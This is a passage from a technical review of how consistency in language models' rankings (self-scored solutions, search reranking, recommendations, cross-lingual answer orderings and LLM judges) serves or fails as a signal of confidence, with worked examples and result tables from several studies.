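Structural uncertainty treats an unstable ranking as a warning, but a stable ranking can still put wrong solutions above right ones. Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, measured how often this happens when models score their own solutions. Take one right solution and one wrong one, and let $p$ be the chance that the model scores the wrong one at least as high. That chance splits into two parts:

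$$p=\underbrace{p^2}_{\text{squared bias}}+\underbrace{p(1-p)}_{\text{variance}}$$

The variance measures how much the order changes when the model repeats the scoring, and the squared bias measures how consistently the order is wrong. If the model misorders a pair half the time, both are 0.25. If it misorders the pair 90% of the time, the ranking is more stable but much less accurate, so the variance falls to 0.09 and the squared bias rises to 0.81.

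Buvanesh and colleagues had Qwen3.5-4B and GPT-OSS 20B generate 128 solutions to each mathematics, programming or puzzle problem, then score them repeatedly. More scoring generally reduced the variance. The bias fell at first and then levelled off. The researchers estimate that bias would make up 91% to 99% of the remaining error as scoring increased.

Gemini 3.1 Pro showed the same pattern on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of tasks that an AI agent carries out on the command line. The model made eight attempts at each task and then chose one. Its accuracy levelled off about nine percentage points below the share of tasks on which at least one attempt succeeded.

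Singh and colleagues found that models identified the right solution more often when they compared solutions in pairs than when they scored each alone, and that this improved accuracy by up to 10%. Buvanesh and colleagues got better results by having the model score random groups of four together. Random groups reduced variance faster than pairs of similar solutions, which are harder to tell apart, but the similar pairs gave lower bias on the programming problems. A method that produces a steadier ranking may therefore be worse at finding the right solution.

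These experiments concern problems with both right and wrong solutions, so they don't test the unanimous errors that Chaudhury and colleagues wanted to catch. But they do show why low instability is weak evidence that an answer is right. Structural uncertainty relies on the model to judge its own solutions, and a model that makes the same mistake each time it judges will still rank them consistently. In a preliminary experiment, Buvanesh and colleagues found that having other models judge Qwen3.5-4B's solutions in its place could reduce the bias.

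## Agreement between repeated rankings in search and recommendation

With structural uncertainty, a model ranks its own solutions so that a developer can score its answer. In search and recommendation, the ranking is the answer, so a developer can request it several times and directly measure how consistent the rankings are.

A search engine often works in two stages. A fast method, such as the keyword-matching formula BM25, picks perhaps 100 passages out of millions. A slower, more capable model, called a reranker, then sorts them by relevance. A language model can do this by reading the query and all 100 passages in one prompt and writing the passage numbers in order.

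Ranking quality varies widely between queries, and measuring it for a new query requires people to judge which passages are relevant. Query performance prediction estimates it without those judgments. With a good estimate, a system could rephrase a difficult query, use a stronger reranker only where needed, or withhold poor passages from a chatbot that would base its answer on them. *AcuRank* (2025) applies the same idea to individual documents, keeping a TrueSkill rating for each and reranking only those whose place is still uncertain. It took 19.7 reranker calls when it used uncertainty to decide when to stop and 22.7 when it waited for the top of the list to stop changing, with similar accuracy.

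### One agreement score for each quality measure

Search researchers use several measures of ranking quality. Precision@$k$ is the share of the first $k$ passages that are relevant. Reciprocal rank is 1 divided by the position of the first relevant passage, and its average over queries is the mean reciprocal rank (MRR). Normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) gives more credit to relevant passages near the top. If $r_m$ is 1 when the passage at position $m$ is relevant and 0 otherwise,

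$$\text{NDCG@}k=\frac{\sum_{m=1}^{k} r_m/\log_2(m+1)}{\text{the same sum for the best possible order}}$$

*Can LLM Rerankers Predict Their Own Ranking Performance?* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a separate agreement score for each measure. The model ranks the passages once at temperature 0, which gives the ranking to be evaluated, and then 20 more times at temperature 1. The consistency score is the average agreement between the first ranking and each of the other 20.

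For precision, agreement is the share of the top $k$ passages that two rankings have in common. For MRR, it is 1 divided by the position that the first ranking's top passage has in the second. For NDCG, it is rank-biased overlap, which compares the two rankings at every depth $d$ down to $k$:

$$\text{agreement}=\frac{\sum_{d=1}^{k}p^{\,d-1}A_d}{\sum_{d=1}^{k}p^{\,d-1}}$$

Here $A_d$ is the share of the top $d$ passages that both rankings contain, and $p=0.9$ gives slightly less weight to each further depth.

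Suppose the first ranking of four documents is A, B, C, D, and the model then produces two more. The table uses $k=2$.

| | Precision | Reciprocal rank | NDCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with A, C, D, B | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Agreement with B, A, C, D | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Consistency score | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Actual quality if B and D are relevant | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Actual quality if A and B are relevant | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

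The second new ranking has the same top two as the original but in a different order, so it agrees perfectly by the precision score and poorly by the other two. The last two rows show the method's limits. The consistency scores depend only on the model's rankings, so they are the same whichever documents are relevant.

### Consistency compared with an external predictor

Guo and colleagues tested four models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, on the 226 TREC Deep Learning search queries from 2019 to 2022, which have relevance grades from human assessors. For comparison, they used QPP-Gen, the method from *Query Performance Prediction using Relevance Judgments Generated by Large Language Models* (2024). QPP-Gen has a language model judge each passage relevant or irrelevant, then computes the quality measure from those judgments.

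The table shows averages over the four models. The correlation is Spearman's, which measures whether queries with higher predicted quality also have higher actual quality. ECE measures the gap between predicted and actual values.

| Quality measure | Correlation: QPP-Gen | Correlation: consistency | ECE: QPP-Gen | ECE: consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NDCG@10 | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Precision@10 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
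| MRR@10 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.21 |

(The MRR correlations leave out the 14-billion-parameter model. QPP-Gen predicted a perfect score for all of that model's 2019 rankings, so it had no correlation for that year.)

Consistency had the lower ECE in 11 of the 12 pairings of model and measure. It also had the higher correlation with NDCG for all four models, but QPP-Gen usually had the higher correlation with precision. Most of the differences in correlation are small for a sample of 226 queries, and the results varied greatly from year to year. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the correlation between consistency and precision was 0.70 on the 2020 queries and 0.15 on the 2021 queries.

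Consistency still overestimated ranking quality on average for every model and measure. For example, the largest model had an NDCG of 0.56 and a consistency of 0.70. That gap of about 0.14 accounts for nearly all of its ECE of 0.15, so a developer with relevance judgments for some queries could remove much of the error by subtracting a constant from the consistency score.

However, a constant would not work for precision on every set of queries. If only two of the 100 passages are relevant, precision@10 can't exceed 0.2, no matter how stable the ranking is. The yearly results fit this. In 2019, about 20 of the 100 passages were relevant on average, and the ECE for precision averaged 0.11 over the four models. In 2022, about eight were relevant, and the ECE averaged 0.25.

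### Training a reranker to estimate its own quality

Measuring consistency requires 20 extra rankings per query, while having the model state its confidence adds only a few tokens. Guo and colleagues asked the Qwen models to give a confidence figure after each ranking. Most figures were above 0.8, although average NDCG was between 0.51 and 0.54 and precision was lower. Larger models' figures were no more accurate.

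The researchers then trained the 7-billion-parameter model in two ways. With Verb-Num, the model learns to write a single number, the expected quality of its ranking. With Verb-List, it learns to mark each of its top passages as relevant (1) or irrelevant (0), and a program computes the ranking's quality from those marks. If the ranking is A, B, C, D and only B and D are relevant, the target for the top two passages is 0.39 with Verb-Num and 0, 1 with Verb-List.

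Training needs relevance labels, but the human labels in MS MARCO, the collection of search queries Guo and colleagues used, are sparse. On average, people had marked only 0.4 of the model's top ten passages per query as relevant. Adding labels from a larger model, Qwen3-32B, raised the average to 5.3. Guo and colleagues trained on 20,000 queries chosen to cover the full range of quality.

The table gives results on the TREC queries for two versions of the model. The second had first learned to rank better by imitating GPT-4o's rankings.

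| Method | Correlation, original | ECE, original | Correlation, better ranker | ECE, better ranker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QPP-Gen | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| QPP-Gen, Qwen3-32B judging | 0.55 | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| Verb-Num | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Verb-List | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.55 | 0.19 |

Verb-Num had the best correlation and Verb-List the best calibration. Verb-List looks like the safer choice because its correlation is only slightly lower and it avoids Verb-Num's large overestimates. Guo and colleagues attribute the remaining overconfidence to Qwen3-32B, which labels too many passages as relevant. On new MS MARCO queries, the original model reached correlations of 0.82 with Verb-Num and 0.77 with Verb-List. Qwen3-32B also supplied labels for that test, so these results partly measure how well the model learned to imitate Qwen3-32B. The comparison leaves out ranking consistency,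 so it doesn't show how much better training is than repeated sampling.

### Recommenders that are most certain when they copy

Consistency did much worse in a study of recommendation, *Towards Realistic Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification for LLM-Based Recommender Systems* (2026). Wu, Chen and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B a user's history and asked them to rank 20 candidates labelled A to T, one of which the user had chosen. The candidates were news articles, books, movies or businesses, with 1,000 cases of each. A ranking counted as an error if the chosen item was not in the top ten. Llama's error rate was 39%, compared with 50% for random ranking.

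To measure ranking consistency, Wu and colleagues sampled five rankings and calculated how much their top-ten sets differed. This disagreement detected wrong rankings with an AUROC of 0.533 for Llama and 0.381 for Qwen, so Qwen's rankings tended to be more stable when they were wrong than when they were right. Comparing the samples with the original ranking instead, as Guo and colleagues do, gave AUROCs of 0.555 for Llama and 0.365 for Qwen.

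Likelihood did worse than consistency and was below chance for both models. Wu and colleagues fed each ranking back into the model with the original prompt and computed the NLL of its first ten labels. As an uncertainty score, this NLL had an AUROC of 0.399 for Llama and 0.306 for Qwen, which means that both models tended to give higher probabilities to the wrong rankings.

A likely cause is that the models often copy the order of the prompt. Llama listed the candidates in that order or its reverse in 46% of its rankings, and Qwen did so in 49%. Once a model has written "A, B, C", the next letter is easy to predict, so a copied list has a very low NLL. But the order in the prompt has little to do with what the user wants, and about half of Llama's copied lists were errors.

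These figures give an estimate of the effect. If 46% of Llama's rankings are copied and about half of those are errors, the error rate for the rest must be about 31% to give 39% overall. Copied lists then make up about 57% of the errors and 39% of the successes. If NLL did nothing except give copied lists lower scores than the others, its AUROC would be

$$0.5-\frac{0.57-0.39}{2}=0.41$$

which is close to the observed 0.399. Copying could therefore explain almost the whole reversal for Llama. For Qwen, the paper doesn't give the error rate of copied lists. If it is also about half, the same calculation gives roughly 0.36, which would leave part of the reversal unexplained.

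Wu and colleagues describe the below-chance scores as an inverse association between uncertainty and error, and show that the results depend on the prompt, the set of items and the order of the candidates. They discuss copying only as one reason why removing part of the user's history sometimes improved the rankings, and do not connect it to the below-chance scores. Recomputing the AUROC of NLL without the copied lists would test whether copying explains those scores.

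Top10Mass, the best score for Llama, was tested both with and without the copied rankings. It uses a second prompt that asks for a single choice, and adds up the probabilities of the ten top-ranked items. Its AUROC was 0.628 on all rankings and 0.612 without the copied ones, so it doesn't depend on copying. It failed for Qwen, with an AUROC of 0.447, because Qwen's most probable choice was the letter A in 82% of cases.

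Reversing the sign of NLL would give AUROCs of 0.601 and 0.694, and the second would be higher than the AUROCs of all eight of the study's main scores for Qwen. A developer could not safely rely on the reversed score, because the sign would probably change again for a model that did not copy.

### More stable recommendations that were better

In an earlier study, *Uncertainty Quantification and Decomposition for LLM-based Recommendation*, Kweon, Jang and colleagues (2025) found the opposite relationship. They trained three models to recommend movies, produced five rankings for each user, and divided the users into four groups by average NDCG. The group with the best recommendations also had the most stable rankings. Training may explain the difference from Wu and colleagues' result by making the models less likely to rely on copying.

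Kweon and colleagues also propose an entropy measure for rankings. Twenty items have about $2.4\times10^{18}$ possible orders, too many to score one by one, so the researchers ask the model for its single best choice and take the probability it assigns to each item. They then treat a ranking as a series of random draws under the Plackett–Luce model, as Pair-Rank does, which lets them simulate rankings quickly and estimate their entropy.

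Wu and colleagues tested a related measure, the entropy of the first choice after averaging the probabilities over five orderings of the candidates. It was the best of the eight scores for Qwen, with an AUROC of 0.559. This fits the copying explanation, because shuffling the candidates partly cancels a preference for the first position.

### EviRank's confidence for each position

A single score for a ranking doesn't show which part of it is doubtful, and a mistake at the top matters more than one near the bottom. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *EviRank*, therefore estimate confidence separately for each position, using three signals from inside the model:

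- how much more closely the model's internal state matches the user's history at this position than at the next;
- how narrowly the model's attention focuses on particular parts of the prompt;
- how much the probability of the model's top choice changes between this position and the next.

The signals are combined by a formula that gives less weight to signals with little evidence. A final step adjusts the result for position. The method requires access to the model's internal states, which most commercial services don't provide.

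Yan and colleagues compared EviRank with label probability, the probability the model gives to its chosen item. They measured concordance, the chance that the less uncertain of two recommendations has the higher NDCG. EviRank did better in all nine pairings of model and dataset, by 1.8 to 5.0 percentage points. The table shows six of these pairings, alongside the results Kweon and colleagues reported for their entropy measure.

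| Model and dataset | Label probability | EviRank | Entropy over rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, MovieLens | 0.544 | 0.575 | 0.572 |
| Mistral, Amazon Grocery | 0.540 | 0.582 | 0.573 |
| Mistral, Steam | 0.554 | 0.593 | 0.587 |
| Llama 3, MovieLens | 0.534 | 0.567 | 0.574 |
| Llama 3, Amazon Grocery | 0.566 | 0.583 | 0.586 |
| Llama 3, Steam | 0.619 | 0.657 | 0.659 |

If the two studies are comparable, making better use of the output probabilities gains about as much as using EviRank's internal signals. But it is unclear whether they are comparable, and EviRank's gains need an independent test. The papers describe different ways of choosing candidates, yet their label-probability results differ by at most 0.001 in these six cases. For Llama 3 on Amazon Grocery and Steam, Yan and colleagues' figures for stated confidence almost exactly match Kweon and colleagues' figures for their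 entropy measure. Yan and colleagues also report that the top 20 included the right item 56% to 88% of the time, although there were only 20 candidates and the right item was always one of them.

The paper's ablations suggest that likelihood contributes little. On MovieLens with Qwen2.5, concordance was 0.587 with all three signals and 0.586 without the probability signal. It was 0.550 with the probability signal alone and 0.576 with attention alone.

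The position adjustment also makes the confidence look more informative than it is. Training pushes the confidence at the right item's position $p$ towards $1/\log_2(p+1)$, which is 1 for first place, 0.63 for second and 0.5 for third. A program that returned these same values for every user would meet the target perfectly. Yan and colleagues show that the trained confidence follows this curve, but this doesn't establish that it distinguishes good placements from bad ones.

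### When several rankings are equally good

If a query has 30 relevant passages, a good reranker could fill its top ten with a different set of them each time, which would give high precision but low consistency. Guo and colleagues found signs of this in the 2021 queries, where precision tended to rise with the number of relevant passages while consistency sometimes fell.

Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, measured the same effect in ordinary question answering. They wrote 12,000 questions with one, two, four or six right answers. For example, a question might ask for one person who received an award within a range of years, with a longer range allowing more right answers. As the number of right answers rose from one to six, the accuracy of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 48% to 62%, but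 the agreement between its samples fell from 51% to 36%. Agreement fell almost three times as much as it did for the 8-billion-parameter version, probably because the larger model can produce more of the right answers and alternates between them.

Agreement had an AUROC of 0.80 on questions with one right answer and 0.75 on a mixture of all four kinds of question. Adding up the probabilities of all the sampled answers, instead of scoring only the leading one, raised the AUROC on the mixture to 0.77.

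Recommendation data record only one item that the user chose, though the user might have liked several others. Some of the "errors" that Wu and colleagues counted may therefore have been good recommendations, which could partly explain an AUROC near 0.5.

Stability can also vary between models that rank equally well. In *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions* (2026), five trained versions of a reranker had NDCG scores within 0.01 of each other. But when the researchers shuffled the input, the sets of passages kept overlapped by 66% on average for one version and 84% for another. A small sample may not measure stability well. In *When Does Permutation Instability Generalize?*, Du (2026) found that disagreement between two rankings poorly predicted disagreement among four others made from new input orders, with correlations between −0.06 and 0.28.

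QPP-Gen and Verb-List assess whether each passage is relevant, so it doesn't matter which of several interchangeable relevant passages the reranker chose. This may be why QPP-Gen, which tends to label too many passages relevant, still predicted precision better than consistency did.

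## Whether an ordering survives translation, rewording and shuffling

The right answer to a question doesn't depend on the question's language, its wording or the layout of the prompt. If changing any of these changes a model's ranking, the ranking partly reflects the form of the prompt, and a developer should trust it less as a sign of confidence. The recommenders that copied the order of their candidates were an extreme case, since reordering the candidates in the prompt would have changed the ranking.

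### Comparing orders across languages with RankC

Qi, Fernández and Bisazza (2023) introduced RankC in *Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models*. A program sorts a fixed list of candidate answers to a question by their likelihood, then does the same with a translation of the question and candidates. RankC measures how stable the likelihood ordering is between the two versions.

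With $N$ candidates, RankC compares the top $j$ places of the two lists at every depth $j$:

$$\text{RankC}=\sum_{j=1}^{N} w_j\,\frac{\text{candidates in both top-}j\text{ lists}}{j},\qquad w_j=\frac{e^{N-j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}e^{N-k}}$$

The weights add up to one, and each is about 2.7 times the next. A dataset's RankC is the average over its questions.

In one of the paper's examples, the question is the original language of the film *The Godfather*, and the model ranks the answers Italian, English, Russian when prompted in English. With three candidates, the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The table shows the score for four possible orders in Spanish, with Kendall's tau for comparison.

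| Order in Spanish | Top-1 overlap | Top-2 overlap | Top-3 overlap | RankC | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian, English, Russian | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Italian, Russian, English | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| English, Italian, Russian | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Russian, English, Italian | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.21 | −1.00 |

Swapping the bottom two candidates lowers RankC slightly and swapping the top two lowers it a lot, whereas either swap lowers tau by the same amount. RankC does not depend on which answer is right, so it is high in the second row, where both lists start with the wrong answer, and low in the third, where the Spanish list starts with the right one.

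Even unrelated orders have a RankC above zero on average, because two lists can overlap by chance. The expected RankC for random orders is 0.47 with three candidates, 0.38 with four, 0.31 with five and 0.16 with ten. Scores from datasets with different numbers of candidates are therefore not directly comparable.

The score depends mostly on whether the two languages share a top answer. With ten candidates, a question scores at least 0.79 if they do and at most 0.37 if they don't. An average of 0.42 would mean that the top answers matched on at most 53% of questions.

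In 2023, Qi and colleagues tested small multilingual models, all now very old, on BMLAMA, a set of factual questions in 17 languages with about ten candidates each. Average RankC across all language pairs was 0.25 for the 3-billion-parameter version of BLOOM and 0.32 for two other models. Across four sizes of BLOOM, from 560 million to 3 billion parameters, accuracy rose from 21% to 26%, but RankC rose only from 0.23 to 0.25. The researchers concluded that larger models knew more facts but were not noticeably more consistent. The rise in RankC looks less negligible when measured from the chance level of 0.16.

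In a larger set of 53 languages, RankC correlated more strongly with the share of tokens that two languages had in common (0.69 to 0.74) than with how closely the languages were related (0.28 to 0.40). An ordering may carry over because the names look the same in writing. BLOOM was more consistent between Russian and Ukrainian than between any other two languages, yet it gave London as David Cameron's place of work in Russian and Moscow in Ukrainian.

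A small editing experiment suggests that RankC measures something about shared knowledge. Qi and colleagues altered BLOOM's parameters so that, in English, it ranked Microsoft above Apple as the company Steve Jobs worked for. The order also flipped in Spanish and Vietnamese, which had a RankC of about 0.5 with English, but not in Hungarian or Greek, which had about 0.25. The same pattern held for all six facts they edited.

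### Training a model to give the same order

Two studies from 2026 use RankC to test ways of making models more consistent. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) chose it in *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency* because a comparison of the full probability distributions over all possible responses cannot be computed. Ranking also avoids problems that arise when languages split into tokens differently or have lower likelihoods overall.

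Direct consistency optimization (DCO) is a training method that multiplies the probability of each candidate answer by the probability of its translation under the translated prompt, then trains the model towards the result in both languages. Suppose the candidate answers are Italian, English and Russian, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 under the English prompt and 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 under the Spanish prompt. Multiplying and rescaling gives 0.26, 0.72 and 0.03, so "English" would become the most probable answer under both prompts. The prompt whose probabilities are more concentrated on one answer has more influence on the result.

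The table shows RankC between English and other languages for five models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. MMMLU tests general knowledge and XCSQA tests common sense.

| Dataset | Candidates | Random orders | Before training | Gain from training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMLU | 4 | 0.38 | 0.61–0.76 | 0.05–0.13 |
| XCSQA | 5 | 0.31 | 0.58–0.65 | 0.05–0.09 |
| BMLAMA | about 10 | 0.16 | 0.39–0.42 | 0.12–0.17 |

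Newer models thus remain far from consistent on BMLAMA, even allowing for its lower chance level. The MMMLU figures need some caution because the candidates are the letters A to D, so a model that always ranked them in that order would have a perfect RankC without using the question.

On BMLAMA, training also raised accuracy outside English by 12 to 18 percentage points, without using any correct answers. Liu and colleagues suggest that models tend to spread their probability widely when they are wrong, so a model's preference is usually firmer in the language where it has the right answer. But when they trained a model on English and Swahili with equal weight, Swahili accuracy rose by 2.3 points and English accuracy fell by 4.8. Giving English more weight removed the loss.

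*A Systematic Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Consistency Enhancement Methods in Multilingual Language Models* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared DCO with three other methods on three smaller models. DCO raised RankC in every test, by 0.06 to 0.20. The only other method that raised it in every test trains the model towards the answer that most languages agree on, and its gains never exceeded about 0.02. A method that treats the English answer as correct lowered Qwen2.5's RankC by 0.08 on MMMLU when training paired English with one other language. Gains on one task carried over poorly to another unless both used the same answer format, which suggests that training mostly changed how the models handled a particular kind of prompt.

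Consistency can also improve without accuracy improving. Training Gemma 3 on pairs of languages raised its RankC on MMMLU by 0.12, while its accuracy fell by 0.4 points. After such training, agreement between languages may be weaker evidence that an answer is right, because the model's wrong answers have also become more consistent across languages.

Some answers ought to differ between languages. A question about restaurant tipping, for example, has a different answer for most English speakers than for most Japanese speakers. The researchers found no systematic loss on such multiple-choice questions, but occasional losses in open-ended answers, mainly outside English.

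### Giving an answer and approving it

A model may rank answers differently when it is asked for an answer than when it is asked whether a proposed answer is right. *RankAlign* (Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues, 2025) calls this difference the generator–validator gap. In one of its examples, Gemma 2 accepts that poodles are mammals, but gives "mammal" a low probability as a continuation of "A poodle is a kind of". In another, the model's most likely continuation of a sentence about what olives are is "fruit", yet it answers "No" when asked whether olives are fruit.

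To measure the gap, they computed two scores for each pair of a question and a candidate answer. The generation score is the log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, of the answer's first token, and the validation score is the log-odds of "Yes" against "No". They then calculated the Pearson correlation between the two scores, first over all pairs and then over right answers alone, because a model that separates right from wrong in both formats will have a high overall correlation even if it orders the right answers differently in each.

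They then trained the model to give "Yes" a higher probability for whichever of two answers had the higher generation score. The table shows results for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. The last column gives the mean reciprocal rank of the right answer among all possible first tokens, before and after training.

| Task | Correlation, all pairs | Correlation, right answers | Right answers, after training | Reciprocal rank, before and after |
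|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming a thing's category | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.19, 0.22 |
| Replacing a word in context | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.18, 0.00 |
| Completing a passage | – | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.79, 0.53 |
| TriviaQA | – | 0.19 | 0.57 | 0.53, 0.10 |

Training made the two orders much more alike, but the model became far worse at producing correct answers on three of the four tasks. Two Llama models with 3 billion parameters got only slightly worse on the last two tasks, so a large decline is not inevitable.

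We would also expect part of the gap in a model with perfect knowledge. "Dog", "pet" and "mammal" compete for generation probability, like the wordings Holtzman and colleagues studied, while a validator can accept all three. A low generation score for "mammal" may mean only that people write "dog" more often.

The correlations also pool many questions, so they don't show whether the model ranks competing answers to a single question the same way in both formats. That comparison matters most here because Pair-Rank uses lists the model generates, while structural uncertainty uses its judgments of finished solutions. If the two orders differ, the scores can disagree even when each is stable.

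### Position effects and averaging over shuffled prompts

Models that compare answers often favor one position in the prompt, such as the first. A simple way to represent this is to add a bonus $b$ for the first position to the Bradley–Terry model. If $\theta_i$ is the logarithm of item $i$'s strength,

$$P(i\text{ wins when shown first})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\theta_j+b)}}$$

Suppose $\theta_i-\theta_j$ is 0.5 and the bonus $b$ for coming first is 1. Item $i$ wins 82% of the time when it comes first and 38% of the time when it comes second. Without the bonus, it would win 62% of the time. The average over both orders is 60%, which is close to 62%, while the rate from either order alone is far off.

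With a list, there are more orders to average over. Four answers have 24 possible orders, and a model may favor the top of the list, the bottom or something less regular. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Permutation-Consensus Listwise Judging for Robust Factuality Evaluation*, tested a method called PCFJudge that shows a model the same answers in seven different orders. Each time, the model scores every answer from 0 to 100 for factual reliability. A program then combines the results into one score per answer, made up of:

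- the average score (50%);
- the average rank, converted to Borda points (25%);
- the share of runs in which the answer came first (20%);
- the share of runs in which the model judged the answer suitably cautious (5%).

The test used 300 questions from RewardBench 2, each with four candidate answers. When shown the answers in a single order, GPT-5.4 picked the best one 86.0% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 86.3%. PCFJudge raised these figures to 91.3% and 89.7%. It corrected 21 of GPT-5.4's wrong choices and made 5 correct ones wrong, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0025). For Claude, it corrected 17 and made 7 wrong, which is weaker evidence (p = 0.064).

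Those results average three complete runs, so they compare 21 model calls per question with one. Huang and colleagues also ran a fairer test, comparing seven calls that all used the same order with seven calls that each used a different order.

| Model | One call | Same order, seven calls | Different orders, seven calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 86.0% | 89.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.3% | 86.7% | 88.0% |

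Repeating the same order had almost no effect, so the gain comes from the shuffling. The gain was ten questions for GPT-5.4 and only four for Claude. The exact formula matters little. Using the average rank alone gave 89.0% and 88.0%, slightly better than using the average score alone, so the ranks were at least as informative as the scores.

If each order gave GPT-5.4 an independent 86% chance of choosing correctly, the right answer would fail to win a majority of seven votes on only about 1% of questions. The actual error rate after voting was 10.7%. Most of the model's mistakes are therefore the same whatever the order, and averaging over permutations can't remove them. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their mathematical argument for voting assumes independent errors, which real models don't have.

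Averaging also hides how much the orders disagreed. An answer that wins four of seven runs is presumably less certain than one that wins all seven, but the researchers use the votes only to choose an answer. To measure confidence, a developer could keep the vote share and test it on questions with known answers.

### Cycles in a model's comparisons

Shuffling removes the effect of position, but a model's comparisons may still form cycles, which no single ranking can fit. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ELSPR*, looked for such cycles in Qwen2.5-Max's pairwise comparisons of seven models' answers to open-ended questions. They showed Qwen2.5-Max each pair in both orders and recorded a tie if its verdict changed.

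The reported non-transitivity of 68% for Qwen2.5-Max is the share of answers that belong to a group in which a chain of wins and ties leads from every answer to every other, not the share of triples that form cycles. A single tie can create a large group. If the model ranks seven answers consistently, except that its verdict on the top and bottom answers depends on which is shown first, that pair counts as a tie and all seven answers fall into one group. The measure is then 100%, although 20 of the 21 comparisons fit one order. The 68% therefore combines true cycles with position effects and exaggerates both.

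Yu and colleagues also tried to reduce the problem through training. Within each group, they reordered the answers by number of wins and discarded the verdicts that disagreed with the new order, about a fifth of the data. A small Qwen model trained on the remaining verdicts had a non-transitivity of 50.5%, compared with 64.3% after training on all the verdicts. Its agreement with human judges rose only from 66.5% to 67.1%, so, as with RankC, consistency was much easier to improve than the quality of the judgments.

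*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) uses a stricter test. In the earlier example, the Bradley–Terry model used win rates of 3/4 and 2/3 to predict that the Australian question would beat the Palauan one six times out of seven. Other models with one score per item and independent noise may predict a different rate, but it can't be lower than the larger of the two win rates, here 3/4. The test is whether the observed rate meets this minimum, a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. A rate of 60% would fail, even though the results wouldn't form a cycle.

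Chawla and colleagues gave seven open-weight models every pair from four sets of 50 items: the populations of American cities, the half-lives of isotopes, jokes, and people whom a runaway car might hit. They used four prompt wordings, showed each pair in both orders, and labelled the options with random letters. They measured the average size of the violations and compared it with the average in data simulated from a single ordering with noise.

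In nearly every case, the violations were larger than noise would produce. They remained within a single wording and order, so neither rewording nor position explains them. GPT-OSS 20B, for instance, would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

The average excess violation was 0.0002 for Qwen 3.6 on city populations but 0.09 for OLMo 3 on the runaway car. The simulation relies on an approximation that works best when the items' scores are close together, so the smallest excesses deserve little weight.

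### Several orderings in one model

Cycles can arise even if every response follows a sensible order, as long as different responses follow different ones. Suppose a third of a model's responses follow each of these orders:

- Australia, Kazakhstan, Palau;
- Kazakhstan, Palau, Australia;
- Palau, Australia, Kazakhstan.

Australia ranks above Kazakhstan in two thirds of the responses, Kazakhstan ranks above Palau in two thirds, and Palau ranks above Australia in two thirds. Voting theorists have known for centuries that voters' rankings can produce the same paradox.

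Chawla and colleagues therefore fitted a mixture of up to five Bradley–Terry models to each set of comparisons. For each comparison, the mixture first picks ordering $k$ with probability $\pi_k$. With probability $\alpha_k$ it then chooses at random, and otherwise it follows that ordering's scores:

$$P(i\text{ beats }j)=\sum_k \pi_k\left[\frac{\alpha_k}{2}+(1-\alpha_k)\frac{e^{\theta_{ik}}}{e^{\theta_{ik}}+e^{\theta_{jk}}}\right]$$

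The number of orderings is the exponential of the entropy of the weights $\pi_k$, so two equally common orderings give 2. Of the 28 pairings of model and task, nine had practically one ordering, and the other 19 had between 1.6 and 4.9. The highest counts are doubtful because the method recovered five orderings poorly in tests on artificial data, and four of the fits did not converge properly.

The researchers checked whether the extra orderings were overfitting by holding back a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicting their results. The mixture usually predicted them at least as well as a single ordering did. Its advantage was largest for half-lives and the runaway car, and small or absent for jokes and city populations. Yet four of the seven models had more than two fitted orderings for city populations, so having more orderings does not guarantee better predictions.

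A mixture of orderings also can't explain all the violations. OLMo 3 had one of the largest excesses on half-lives, 0.08, but its best fit on them had only one ordering. Chawla and colleagues mention correlated noise as an alternative explanation. A model might instead compare different pairs by different criteria, such as age for one pair and occupation for the next. The evidence against a single ordering is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular number of orderings.

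### One strength per item

These results create three difficulties for any score that fits one Bradley–Terry strength to each item. First, conflicting firm orders can look like indifference. In the example with three orders, the best fit gives all three questions equal strength and predicts that each wins half the time, just as it would for a model with no preferences.

Complete lists would distinguish the two cases, because a model with no preferences would produce all six possible orders and the mixture would produce only three. Single comparisons lose this information because they don't show which ordering each reply followed. Asking for ranked lists, as Pair-Rank does, therefore has an advantage, although Pair-Rank also breaks the lists into pairs when it fits them.

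The second difficulty is that the result can depend on which pairs the program picks. If it compares Australia with Kazakhstan and Kazakhstan with Palau, the fitted strengths are 4 for Australia, 2 for Kazakhstan and 1 for Palau, so Australia comes first. If it compares Kazakhstan with Palau and Palau with Australia, Kazakhstan comes first. Relative confidence compares only a small share of the possible pairs, and structural uncertainty picks a new set in each trial, so a cycle that stayed the same in every trial would look like instability.

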